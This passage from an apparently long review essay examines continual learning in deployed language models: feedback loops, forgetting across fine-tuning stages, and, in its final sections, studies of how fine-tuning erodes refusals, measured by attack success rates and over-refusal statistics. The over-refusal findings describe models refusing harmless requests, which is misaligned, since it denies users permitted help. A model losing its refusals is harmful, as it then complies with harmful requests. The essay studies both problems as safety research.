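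This theory comes close to directly comparing continuous updating with fine-tuning in stages, and it favours stages, as far as upper bounds can show. With strongly convex losses, the two schedules converge under the same condition, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Deploying every update works well when feedback is weak, but deploying less often converges faster when feedback is strong. In this theory, interleaving in small steps therefore slows convergence more as users' influence grows, even though it can reduce forgetting by mixing tasks.

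Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. They use a looser notion of stability that applies to a mixture of models instead of a single one. A learning algorithm has no regret if its average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random among the models such an algorithm has produced, no fixed model does noticeably better on the data that results from this mixture.

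In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. No single stable model exists, and a developer who retrains only on the latest data gets predictions that alternate between 0 and 1 and are always wrong. A developer who starts at 0 and retrains on all the data so far gets 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approaches one half. Retraining on all the data is a form of replay, the usual remedy for forgetting, and here it also steadies the feedback loop.

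Replay slows drift in the model with one weight but does not stop it. With $\varepsilon = 1.1$ and training on all past data, the weight is about 11 after 1,000 rounds and still growing, whereas training on only the latest data gives a number with 43 digits. The sequence of weights under replay still counts as nearly stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, because no fixed weight would have done much better on the data gathered. Their theorem therefore does not limit how far a model can drift from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. It also does not establish whether gradient descent on a language model has no regret, since the standard proofs need convex losses.

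Drift limits address the runaway directly. Hardt adds a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the loss, which changes the example to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1 + 1.1\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}$$

Because the weight starts at zero, this penalises distance from the starting model, much like the penalty that keeps language models near their original behaviour during reinforcement learning. Any $\delta$ above 0.1 makes retraining converge, but the model stays wrong in both of these examples. With $\delta = 0.5$ the weight settles at 2.5, where the outcome is 3.75, and with $\delta = 0.2$ it settles at 10, where the outcome is 12. Hardt proves more generally that suitable penalties recover the direction, but not the size, of whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, even if that part is small.

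Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of human text and their own output. If each round's data are 10% fresh human text and 90% output of the latest model, the distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth per round and falls to a tenth of its initial value in 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds to the pool in the same proportions, the old data slow the correction of old errors. The distance after $t$ rounds then shrinks only as $t^{-0.1}$, and a tenfold reduction takes around ten billion rounds. Hardt assumes unlimited data, perfect training in each round and, most importantly, a supply of human text that the model has not affected. Users' replies to a chatbot hardly meet that last condition.

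### Feedback loops in the laboratory

Supporters of the continuity view can answer that none of this is unique to deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has just written, so every update changes the next batch of data. Perdomo and colleagues themselves describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. Fine-tuning research already covers reinforcement learning, and models trained this way have not generally fallen into runaway feedback loops.

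People have also been part of the loop for years. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their models about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to recent versions and chose between their answers, and those choices shaped the next version. More recent systems involve people much less. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, call language-model systems self-evolving if the current model guides how its future training data is generated and selected.

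The reply refutes the claim that feedback loops are new, but whether it shows more than that depends on which parts of the data the model can influence. A training example in reinforcement learning consists of a prompt, an answer and a score. In a typical laboratory run, the developer fixes the prompts and the scoring rule, so the model influences only the answers. The training program can compute the probability of any answer and how a change to the weights would alter it, and standard reinforcement learning methods use this to calculate the update. During deployment, the model can also influence what users ask next and what they approve of, but nobody has a formula for how a change to the weights alters either. An update that ignores this influence wrongly treats users' reactions as fixed.

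The crowdworkers of 2022 were more like real users, since they wrote their own prompts and their standards could shift as they grew used to the model. But they were paid to follow instructions, and a paid worker keeps writing prompts when a model disappoints, whereas a customer may leave. The weekly schedule also matches the less frequent deployment that the theory favours when feedback is strong. This is good evidence that a loop with people in it can improve a model over a modest number of rounds. However, we cannot infer $\varepsilon$ for millions of customers from it, and in the example with one weight, everything after the first round depends on that value.

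Even well-behaved loops need different statistics from a single fine-tuning run. Gao and colleagues split each new model's error into sampling error from the current round and error inherited through data that earlier, slightly wrong models helped produce. In the example with one weight, if each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the accumulated error levels off at $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$, which is 1.15 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 2.29 for $\varepsilon = 0.9$. Gao and colleagues tested conventional confidence regions in several settings, including a language-model system whose router influences which responses it samples for its own training. The regions could miss the stable model substantially more often than their stated error rate.

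The basic theory also assumes that users always produce the same data in response to a given model, whenever the developer deploys it. This makes laboratory evidence look better than it is, because people who have learned to get past a model's refusals still know how after the developer restores last month's weights. Researchers have extended the framework to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, and Farina and Perdomo show that their result on mixtures carries over to that case.

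### Learning that never stops

A feedback loop alone does not make learning endless. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the weight is almost 2 after ten rounds, and the developer could freeze it there because retraining would change practically nothing. Learning would have to continue only if there were another reason, such as a world that keeps changing.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which none of the best agents ever stops learning. The definition starts from a set of base behaviours. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that an agent switches among these fixed strategies according to a learning rule. It stops learning if it eventually adopts one of them for good, which a continual learning agent never does.

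The obvious base behaviours for a language model are the possible settings of its weights, in which case a model keeps learning until its weights are frozen. But one could also choose strategies that ignore everything said earlier. A frozen model that reads a growing file of notes might never settle on one of these, and would then count as a continual learner although its weights never change. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning in deployed systems, acknowledges that a different set of strategies or a different learning rule can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. It describes the usual practice, in which a model is trained, fixed and later retrained, as a series of non-continual problems. This is nearly the same as the continuity view.

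Abel and colleagues show that one precise definition covers several familiar problems, including the usual forms of continual supervised learning. Their choice of the best agent as the standard is a stipulation. Serving a chatbot's users is a continual problem if no frozen model could do as well indefinitely as one that keeps learning, which is a question of fact. Since laws, software and news change, probably no frozen model could. But the definition describes the best agents, and an actual model that never stops learning may do worse than one its developer retrains once a year.

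Kumar and colleagues start from a goal instead. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the learner maximises its long-run average reward

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

under a limit on computation, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Several consequences conflict with the way fine-tuning studies usually keep score. Forgetting something that will never come up again costs nothing, so it isn't catastrophic. The theory of linear regression counted the same loss as an error, because it averaged over every task the model had ever seen.

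The gap between the learner and an ideal one also typically persists. If a fact changes every 100 steps and the learner needs five steps to learn each change, it will be wrong 5% of the time however long it runs, whereas the bounds for random task orders fall toward zero. Constant adaptation can help even if the environment follows a fixed pattern. For example, if a small model has room for either tax law or travel advice, and its users alternate between the two for weeks at a time, it performs best by relearning whichever topic they are currently asking about.

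These results depend on the goal chosen for the learner. They show that a learner that never stops learning can rationally forget, so a developer who judges learners by their memory of old tasks may reject a good one. They do not show that a language model behaves differently after 10,000 updates from users than after 10,000 updates in a laboratory. A deployed model has had only finitely many updates at any moment, so Hubinger's equivalence still holds.

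Long-run average reward also leaves out some of what matters in deployment. A learner that fails completely for its first million steps and then always succeeds has the same average as one that succeeds from the start. The average can also fail to reflect the irreversible harms that worried Hubinger, because losing reward at one step doesn't change the average in the limit unless the damage lowers later rewards too.

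## Knowledge and skills across a sequence of fine-tuning stages

In most experiments on sequential fine-tuning, researchers choose all the data before training starts, so people's reactions to the model can't influence the data. These experiments can still test whether a model that learns in many stages retains less than one that learns the same material all at once. They bear directly on a claim in a position paper by the vendor Baseten that, for narrow tasks such as summarising documents, ten fine-tunes on 100,000 examples each differ little from one on a million. Baseten offered no experiment to support this claim.

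The claim follows directly from the update equation under some conditions. If a developer shuffles the million examples, goes through them once with a constant step size, and preserves the training program's full state between runs, pausing after every 100,000 examples does not change the result.

The schedules differ if the program goes through the data several times. With three passes, a single long run returns to every example in its last third. In ten short runs, the program sees the first 100,000 examples only during the first tenth of the training, and the remaining 2.7 million presentations are all of other examples.

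Baseten made an exception for a model that works like an employee, with open-ended tasks and instructions given only once. More broadly, the company argues that continual learning becomes riskier as models become more general. Any update to a general model could break an unrelated ability, while a model that only handles insurance claims has few other abilities to damage.

### Splitting the data without changing it

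Lee and Storkey (2025), in *Chunking*, measured the effect of splitting training data into stages separately from the effect of changing the data between stages. They trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on two collections of photographs under three conditions. In the first, the network had all the images at once. In the second, it received them in ten chunks, each with the same mixture of classes, and could not return to a chunk after finishing it. In the third, the usual test of continual learning, each of the ten chunks contained different classes. In both split conditions, the training method also replayed a few thousand stored images.

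| Image collection | All at once | Ten similar chunks | Ten parts with different classes | Share of the loss due to splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6% | 50.5% | 39.0% | 47% |

About half of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred even though the kind of data never changed. Accuracy was lower with smaller chunks. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, it was only about 45% with chunks of 1,000.

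Lee and Storkey traced the loss to forgetting. At the end of each chunk of 1,000 images, the network classified all of them correctly, but soon afterwards its accuracy on them was no better than on images it had never seen. Of six established methods against forgetting, only replay beat plain training, and only when the chunks were tiny, because the stored images made them effectively larger. Averaging the weights from the end of every chunk worked better, raising accuracy by 4 to 12 points at the smallest chunk sizes.

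This is a smaller problem for Baseten's claim than it first appears, because Lee and Storkey trained on each chunk 50 or 100 times, far more than is common in fine-tuning language models, and started most of their networks from random weights. When they started from a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, the loss on CIFAR-100 was only about 10 points, even with chunks of 100 images. The loss was still about 30 points on photographs of different aircraft models, which the general collection hardly covered.

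If language models behave similarly, splitting the training data does little harm when the new data resemble what the model already knows, as in Baseten's example of summarising documents. It may do more harm when a company wants its model to learn an internal product catalogue. Small updates also don't by themselves bring a learner closer to ordinary training, because training on a chunk of 100 examples 50 times has a very different effect from training on it once.

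### Invented facts, one at a time

Baseten's own laboratory has since studied a case much closer to the instruction given once. Charles O'Neill, who co-wrote the position paper, led the work. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), the team taught twenty invented facts in sequence to Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model with about four billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new set of LoRA matrices and merged it into the model before starting on the next.

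The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements presented the fact in two fixed formats, while varied examples presented it in 24 ways, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation, and contrasts with common knowledge. After training, the model answered new questions. Some required it to combine the fact with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

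After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. With a different set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. Even when trained on repeated statements for eight times the usual length, the model could recite a fact but showed no consistent improvement in applying it.

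O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model retains a fact better when trained on varied examples. They trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, and varied the training data for each part independently.

| How the model learned the original fact | Retention after ten repeated-statement facts | Retention after ten varied-example facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
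| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the data for the original fact made no clear difference. For a model that learns from many users, this would mean that explaining a correction well does not protect it. Whether the model retains the correction would depend mostly on how it learns other people's corrections.

It is less certain why varied examples preserve earlier facts better than one repeated sentence. Training on the repeated sentence moves the weights further in the same number of steps, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so varied data may help partly because each update is smaller. They also tried forcing each new set of LoRA matrices to act on different directions from the earlier ones. This more than halved the overlap, but retention on the harder questions only rose from 44.4% to 46.7%, which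 they did not treat as an improvement.

Much of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that when the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but now failed every question about it, typically 69% of the original increase in the probability of the factual sentence remained. Two thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later, as if the question now retrieved the wrong fact. The remaining knowledge is useful to a researcher looking for a way to recover it, but a user still gets a wrong answer.

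The sequence also damaged unrelated skills. On 100 general questions, mostly mathematics and academic knowledge, the score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after only twenty facts, even with varied examples. However, the model was small and its training was unusually concentrated. Each update used a single example, and each stage taught one fact, which often contradicted what the model had already learned. The result therefore suggests caution about one-off instructions, but it neither confirms nor refutes the claim about batches of 100,000.

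An earlier version of the study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), included sequences of up to 100 later facts. None of the interventions tested kept earlier facts reachable, and the study concluded that context is more reliable than weights for facts that must survive later learning. The model could still use a forgotten fact when the prompt included it. On this evidence, a file of notes would serve Baseten's hypothetical employee better than nightly retraining.

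### How far training moves the model

Researchers have looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting without testing every old skill. An obvious candidate is how much the weights change, which developers can limit by freezing some layers. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied how many layers of a ResNet-18 could change, from the last block to the whole network. They tested five methods for reducing forgetting on five image collections, with eleven task orders for each.

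Training more layers went with larger updates and more forgetting. Iordache and colleagues had also described a reason to expect less forgetting, since a network with more trainable weights has more room to keep tasks apart. The ranking of the five methods often changed with the number of trainable layers, so a method that looks best when the whole network can change may not be best when a developer trains only part of it. The study used small image networks, and its rankings need not apply to language models, but it is a reason for caution about extending a single result on LoRA to full retraining or the reverse.

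Change in a model's behaviour appears to predict forgetting better than change in its weights does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the older skills nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning made some of them worse.

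Across both methods, forgetting followed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the original model. For one prompt, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to an answer $y$. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this over prompts from the new task, so the measure requires no data from old tasks.

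The training method matters when a question has two correct answers. Suppose the original model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 20%. In reinforcement learning, the model writes both A and B, and the scoring rule rewards both. In an idealised case, the ratio of A to B stays the same while wrong answers become rare. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer might happen to supply only B.

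| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong answers | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Rewarded for any correct answer | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 0.30 |
| Trained to imitate B | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.19 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the one that imitates B has moved about seven times as far from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the original.

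They also tested other explanations and found that the important factor was on-policy data, meaning answers the model generated itself. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning that also used wrong answers, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues had instead attributed the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of wrong answers, which it makes less probable.

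Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this benefit. In a small experiment with images of digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models, it accounted for 71%, so it is useful for monitoring forgetting but doesn't fully predict it.

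The result partly supports the continuity view, because it gives developers a quantity they could track through any number of updates. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time, and small steps can add up, as they do in the linear models. The abstract of the earlier study of invented facts reports that damage to unrelated abilities also followed KL divergence from the original model across a sequence of writes, so developers would need to track divergence from the tested checkpoint.

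Some evidence suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning lasts beyond one stage. Baseten cites an experiment with seven consecutive tasks involving images and text, in which supervised fine-tuning caused significant forgetting and reinforcement learning caused almost none. O'Neill and colleagues found a smaller benefit from on-policy data, which the model being trained writes itself, when they taught facts by distillation. In this method, the model imitates a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. After twenty facts, retention was 13% when the copy wrote the answers and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, when the model being trained wrote them. Plain supervised training on varied examples did better, at 46%.

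Deployment could supply both on-policy and off-policy data. If a user approves or rejects an answer, the model can learn from its own text, which is on-policy. If a user rewrites the answer, the correction is off-policy, and imitating it may change the model much more. The model's own answers also become less on-policy with each update to its weights. Baseten describes work by the company Thinking Machines in which supervised training on a fixed batch of a model's own answers degraded the model for a similar reason.

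### New subjects and changed facts

Staying close to the original model makes sense when fine-tuning adds a new subject and everything the model learned before is still true, but it makes less sense when the world has changed. After a country elects a new president, for example, the model should stop giving the old name.

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning weakens an update when the model is confident and the training example contradicts it. Such conflicts produce very large gradients that overwrite existing knowledge, and weakening them greatly reduces forgetting. Baseten objects that the method also suppresses corrections, because the same conflict occurs when a confident belief has become false.

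A related weakness of on-policy learning is that it can only reinforce answers the model already gives sometimes. If a model produces the new president's name once in a million attempts, training will take about a million attempts, on average, to get one correct answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the name immediately. A deployed learner would probably need both methods, and would forget more whenever it relied on supervised corrections.

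The invented facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments mostly contradicted what the model already knew, so they were more like changed facts than new subjects. The model's poor retention of them may therefore overstate how much a model forgets when it learns to use a new software library. The result is more relevant to a model that has to keep up with changes in prices, laws and officeholders, where each correction conflicts with something the model learned earlier.

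### Blocked and interleaved order

Most fine-tuning experiments use blocked order, finishing one task before starting the next. If interleaving many users' requests brings the data close to a shuffled mixture, and the model sees each example about once, blocked experiments exaggerate how much a deployed model would forget. Training on a shuffled mixture, which is the best-understood kind, would then be a good guide to learning during deployment, and this would strongly support the continuity view.

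*Forget About It* (2025) compares language models trained on two tasks in sequence with models trained on a mixture of both. Models that learned mathematics and then either law or programming lost almost all their gains in mathematics after the second task. Models trained on a mixture did well on both tasks.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in the vision language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model had to work out how far to move a misplaced block and judge whether a tower of blocks would stand. With supervised fine-tuning in blocked order, it quickly got worse at moving the block once it began learning to judge towers. With interleaved data, it did reasonably well at both. Reinforcement learning preserved both skills even in blocked order, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account of on-policy data. This was a side experiment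 with only two tasks. The paper's main finding was that none of the training methods taught the model a general understanding of physics.

Mixing tasks during training has drawbacks that a test of forgetting can miss. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), transformers, the kind of network behind language models, learned to continue examples of linear and quadratic functions. Those trained on one type of function and then the other forgot the earlier type much more than those with mixed training. However, they adapted fastest when the examples in their context switched from one type to the other, while transformers with randomly mixed training adapted most slowly and least completely.

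*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) reports that interleaving beats blocking when the data sources agree, but that blocking does better when they conflict. Users of a deployed model would often have conflicting preferences. For instance, one company might want dates written with the day first, while another wants the month first.

In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems written in two incompatible but equally correct conventions. Chen presented the same data in ten orders, keeping the total amount of training constant. The orders ranged from fully mixed, through alternating blocks of different lengths, to all of one convention followed by all of the other.

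The effect of the order depended on the step size. When the step size fell towards zero at the end of training, as is usual in fine-tuning, nine of the ten orders gave similar models, in which 41% to 49% of the correct answers followed one of the conventions. The fully blocked order gave 87%. With a constant step size, the orders differed much more, and longer blocks had larger effects. Across eight of the mixed orders, the share varied by 22 percentage points, compared with 4 when the step size fell.

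Chen explains this with an upper bound on the effect of order:

$$\text{effect of order} \le \tau \cdot \max_t a(t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time the data take to alternate between the sources, and $a(t)$ measures how strongly the final weights depend on what happened at time $t$. A constant step size gives the last few updates a large influence, and decreasing it over time prevents them from dominating.

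A model with a single weight behaves the same way. Suppose examples from one source have the value 0 and examples from the other have the value 1, so the fair compromise is a weight of 0.5. Each update moves the weight 1% of the way towards the current example. After many alternating blocks, ending with a block of ones, the weight is 0.50 if each block contains one example, 0.63 if it contains 54, and 0.99 if it contains 500.

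A model that learns indefinitely has no planned end at which to lower the learning rate, so Chen's runs with a constant rate are the better guide to deployment. The order of training mattered in those runs. Order should still have little effect if requests from thousands of users alternate quickly. It would have a larger effect on a personal assistant whose owner spends one month on a tax return and the next planning a wedding, or on a public chatbot during an election, when many users ask about the same subject at once.

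Training order mainly affected which convention the model adopted, not how many problems it could solve. In the runs with a falling step size, the number of answers correct under either convention stayed within about 10% between orders. When Chen marked the intended convention in the prompt, the effect of order nearly disappeared. A deployed model that had information about whose preferences applied might avoid much of this conflict in the same way. Chen, the sole author, compared the orders in detail on only one model with one amount of training. The difference between blocked and mixed training and the benefit of marking the convention also appeared in a second model, Qwen3-8B, but its results for the intermediate orders did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance.

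Interleaving thus supports the continuity view for a shared model with a steady mix of users, although the right comparison is with training at a constant step size. It supports that view much less for personal models.

### Whether forgetting was the wrong problem

In his May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers concentrated on catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, which turned out to be the wrong problems. Much of the older work used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. In wider networks, fewer weights receive large gradients from any one task, and the gradients from different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so learning one task disturbs another less.

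Lampinen adds that forgetting often affects access to knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Several studies found that information about an earlier task survived inside a network after its performance had fallen, and that retraining only the output layers could restore much of the lost performance. O'Neill and colleagues' result on the surviving probability of forgotten facts is consistent with this. The drop they found in general test scores fits less well, but a model with four billion weights is small by current standards, and Lampinen argues that forgetting shrinks with scale. Nearly all the direct comparisons in language models relevant to blocked order or on-policy data used models with three to eight billion weights, so they don't show how much of the forgetting would remain in the largest models. They also provide little evidence about much longer sequences or about whether a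 model would keep its refusals.

Lampinen considers positive transfer, in which learning one thing makes it easier to learn or understand another, an unsolved problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they don't learn an unfamiliar field as quickly or reliably as that experience would suggest. They can often learn a new task from examples in their context, but no general method makes what they learned available in later conversations.

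Lee and Storkey had noticed a simple version of this failure. Each new chunk of data in their experiment came from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so training on it could in principle have improved the network's performance on images it had already seen. Instead, that performance fell, and accuracy on unfamiliar images rose more slowly than it would have if all the data had been available at once. A model that never learned anything new would get a perfect score on a test that measures only forgetting. Learning during deployment is meant to make later work easier, so experimenters would need to measure more than retention.

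## Safety training across a sequence of fine-tuning stages

Lost safety training is harder for users to notice than a forgotten fact, because the model may handle ordinary requests as well as before and behave differently only when someone asks for something harmful. Researchers therefore measure safety separately, using the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with) and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process).

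Qi and colleagues showed that a single round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They later attributed this to safety training mainly affecting the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse, but if fine-tuning teaches it to start answering directly, little else may stop it from giving a harmful answer.

### Three harmless tasks in six orders

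Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, followed this loss over several stages. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate code, summarize German texts, and answer science questions. Each stage used 5,000 examples of one task, and they merged that stage's LoRA matrices into the model before starting the next. After every stage, they gave the model 240 harmful requests and had a separate model judge its answers.

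Before any fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests and Llama with 5.8%. The rate was higher after fine-tuning on three tasks in sequence, in all six possible orders.

| Order of tasks | Mistral: final attack success rate | Llama: final attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
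| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

All six sequences contained the same 15,000 examples. Chance explains little of the spread in final rates, since repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

The effect of a task depended heavily on what the model had learned before it. Science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when they came first, but by 12.9 and 21.7 points when they came last. Code raised it by 24.6 points when it came first and lowered it by 2.5 and 14.2 points when it came last. Testing each task on a fresh model and adding up the effects would not have predicted these results. The update equation behind the continuity view does not imply that effects are additive, but a developer who relies on studies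 of single stages may assume they are.

The damage also occurred when the subject stayed the same. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models on three batches of code in a row, with a third as much data in total, the attack success rate still rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Replaying refusals or matching the original outputs

Replay can limit this damage, but it can mean two different things. A developer can train the model again on stored prompts with approved answers, or can use the stored prompts to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each method alone, both together, and neither. They stored 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers, and mixed all 500 into every stage. The loss was

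$$L = L_{\text{tasks}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ were each either 0 or 1. $L_{\text{answers}}$ is low when the model gives the stored answers. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the average squared difference between the scores that the current model and the original assign to every possible next piece of text.

The table gives averages over three of the six orders. It includes over-refusal on a standard set of 250 harmless requests and on a harder set of 500.

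| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal, standard / hard | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal, standard / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 4.8% / 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% / 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% / 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% / 11.1% |
| Tasks and stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% / 77.2% |
| Tasks and matched outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% / 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% / 74.9% |
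| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% / 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% / 72.3% |

Training on stored answers nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harder harmless requests. Training the models to match their original outputs kept both close to their original behavior. This preserved Llama's low attack success rate, but also its excessive caution and Mistral's compliance with about half of the harmful requests. A developer therefore has to decide whether the original model's behavior is worth preserving.

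Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a company that tested only those tasks would not notice the extra refusals. Changing the mix of stored examples gives some control over these refusals. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

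Loss of safety training also may not fully explain the results of training the models on the tasks alone. Llama's compliance rose by about 33 points on harmful requests and 61 points on the harder harmless ones, so much of the change was a general increase in willingness to answer. Users of an overcautious model would welcome part of that increase.

Matching worked better in an earlier study of a single fine-tuning stage. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it on one new task. Without matching, the attack success rate was 66.0% after training on harmless mathematics, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after classifying film reviews. Matching the model's earlier outputs on stored harmful prompts kept the rate below 1% in all three cases. The difference from Mistral's 46.7% makes sense, because the Llama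 model had just learned to refuse, so matching its outputs would preserve those refusals.

Alssum and colleagues also replaced part of the users' data with harmful examples, which is closer to what a deployed learner might receive. With 10% harmful data, attack success rates were 77% to 87% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% to 6% after matching outputs on stored prompts. Over-refusal was 9% to 16% with matching, versus about 1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Another method needed no stored safety examples, because it kept the model's internal activations on the users' own data close to the original ones. With this method, 2.7% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the mathematics data were harmful, and 55.6% succeeded when 20% were. Matching still held the rate to 4.8% with 30% harmful data. A company that learns from live conversations would not know the harmful share in advance, so a method that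 fails this abruptly would be a poor choice.

### Which examples do the damage

A developer might also avoid some of the damage by leaving out certain training examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in sequence. They sorted the examples by gradient size, and their method trains on the 20% of each batch closest to the median.

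| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

These attack success rates are averages over the checkpoints in the sequence. Choosing the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing medium ones. Limiting the size of each gradient without discarding any examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 31.2%, so the size of the steps alone does not explain the damage.

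The harmful gradients came mostly from harmless examples with very short answers. In a sample of the general instructions, answers in the high-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the medium group. Bach and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of format, since the aligned models had learned to give long answers. If the same is true of conversations, training on a user's short but correct reply could do more damage than training on a long one.

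Ruellan and Benavides-Prado build on the idea of a safety basin, a region around the aligned weights. Peng and colleagues had found that random changes to the weights leave refusals intact within this region, but that safety collapses abruptly at its edge. A series of updates could therefore bring a model close to the edge while it still passed every test of its refusals. The fine-tuning sequences of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fit this picture only partly, since attack success rose unevenly and sometimes fell.

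Safety can also erode when the later stages teach values. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on six sets of human preferences in turn, including sets about helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. After plain sequential training, its answers averaged 39.7 when scored by another language model, compared with 57.0 when it had trained on all six sets together. The large benefit from mixing the sets supports the argument that interleaving would protect a deployed learner.

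Li and colleagues' own method reached 57.4 without training on all the sets at once. It replays stored examples and reduces the part of each LoRA update that overlaps with earlier updates. It also trains less on preferences the model already has by multiplying the usual loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's implied probability that the preferred answer is better. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$. However, they scored answer quality, not attack success rate. A model could write better answers to most questions and still comply with more harmful requests.

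### Erased or suppressed

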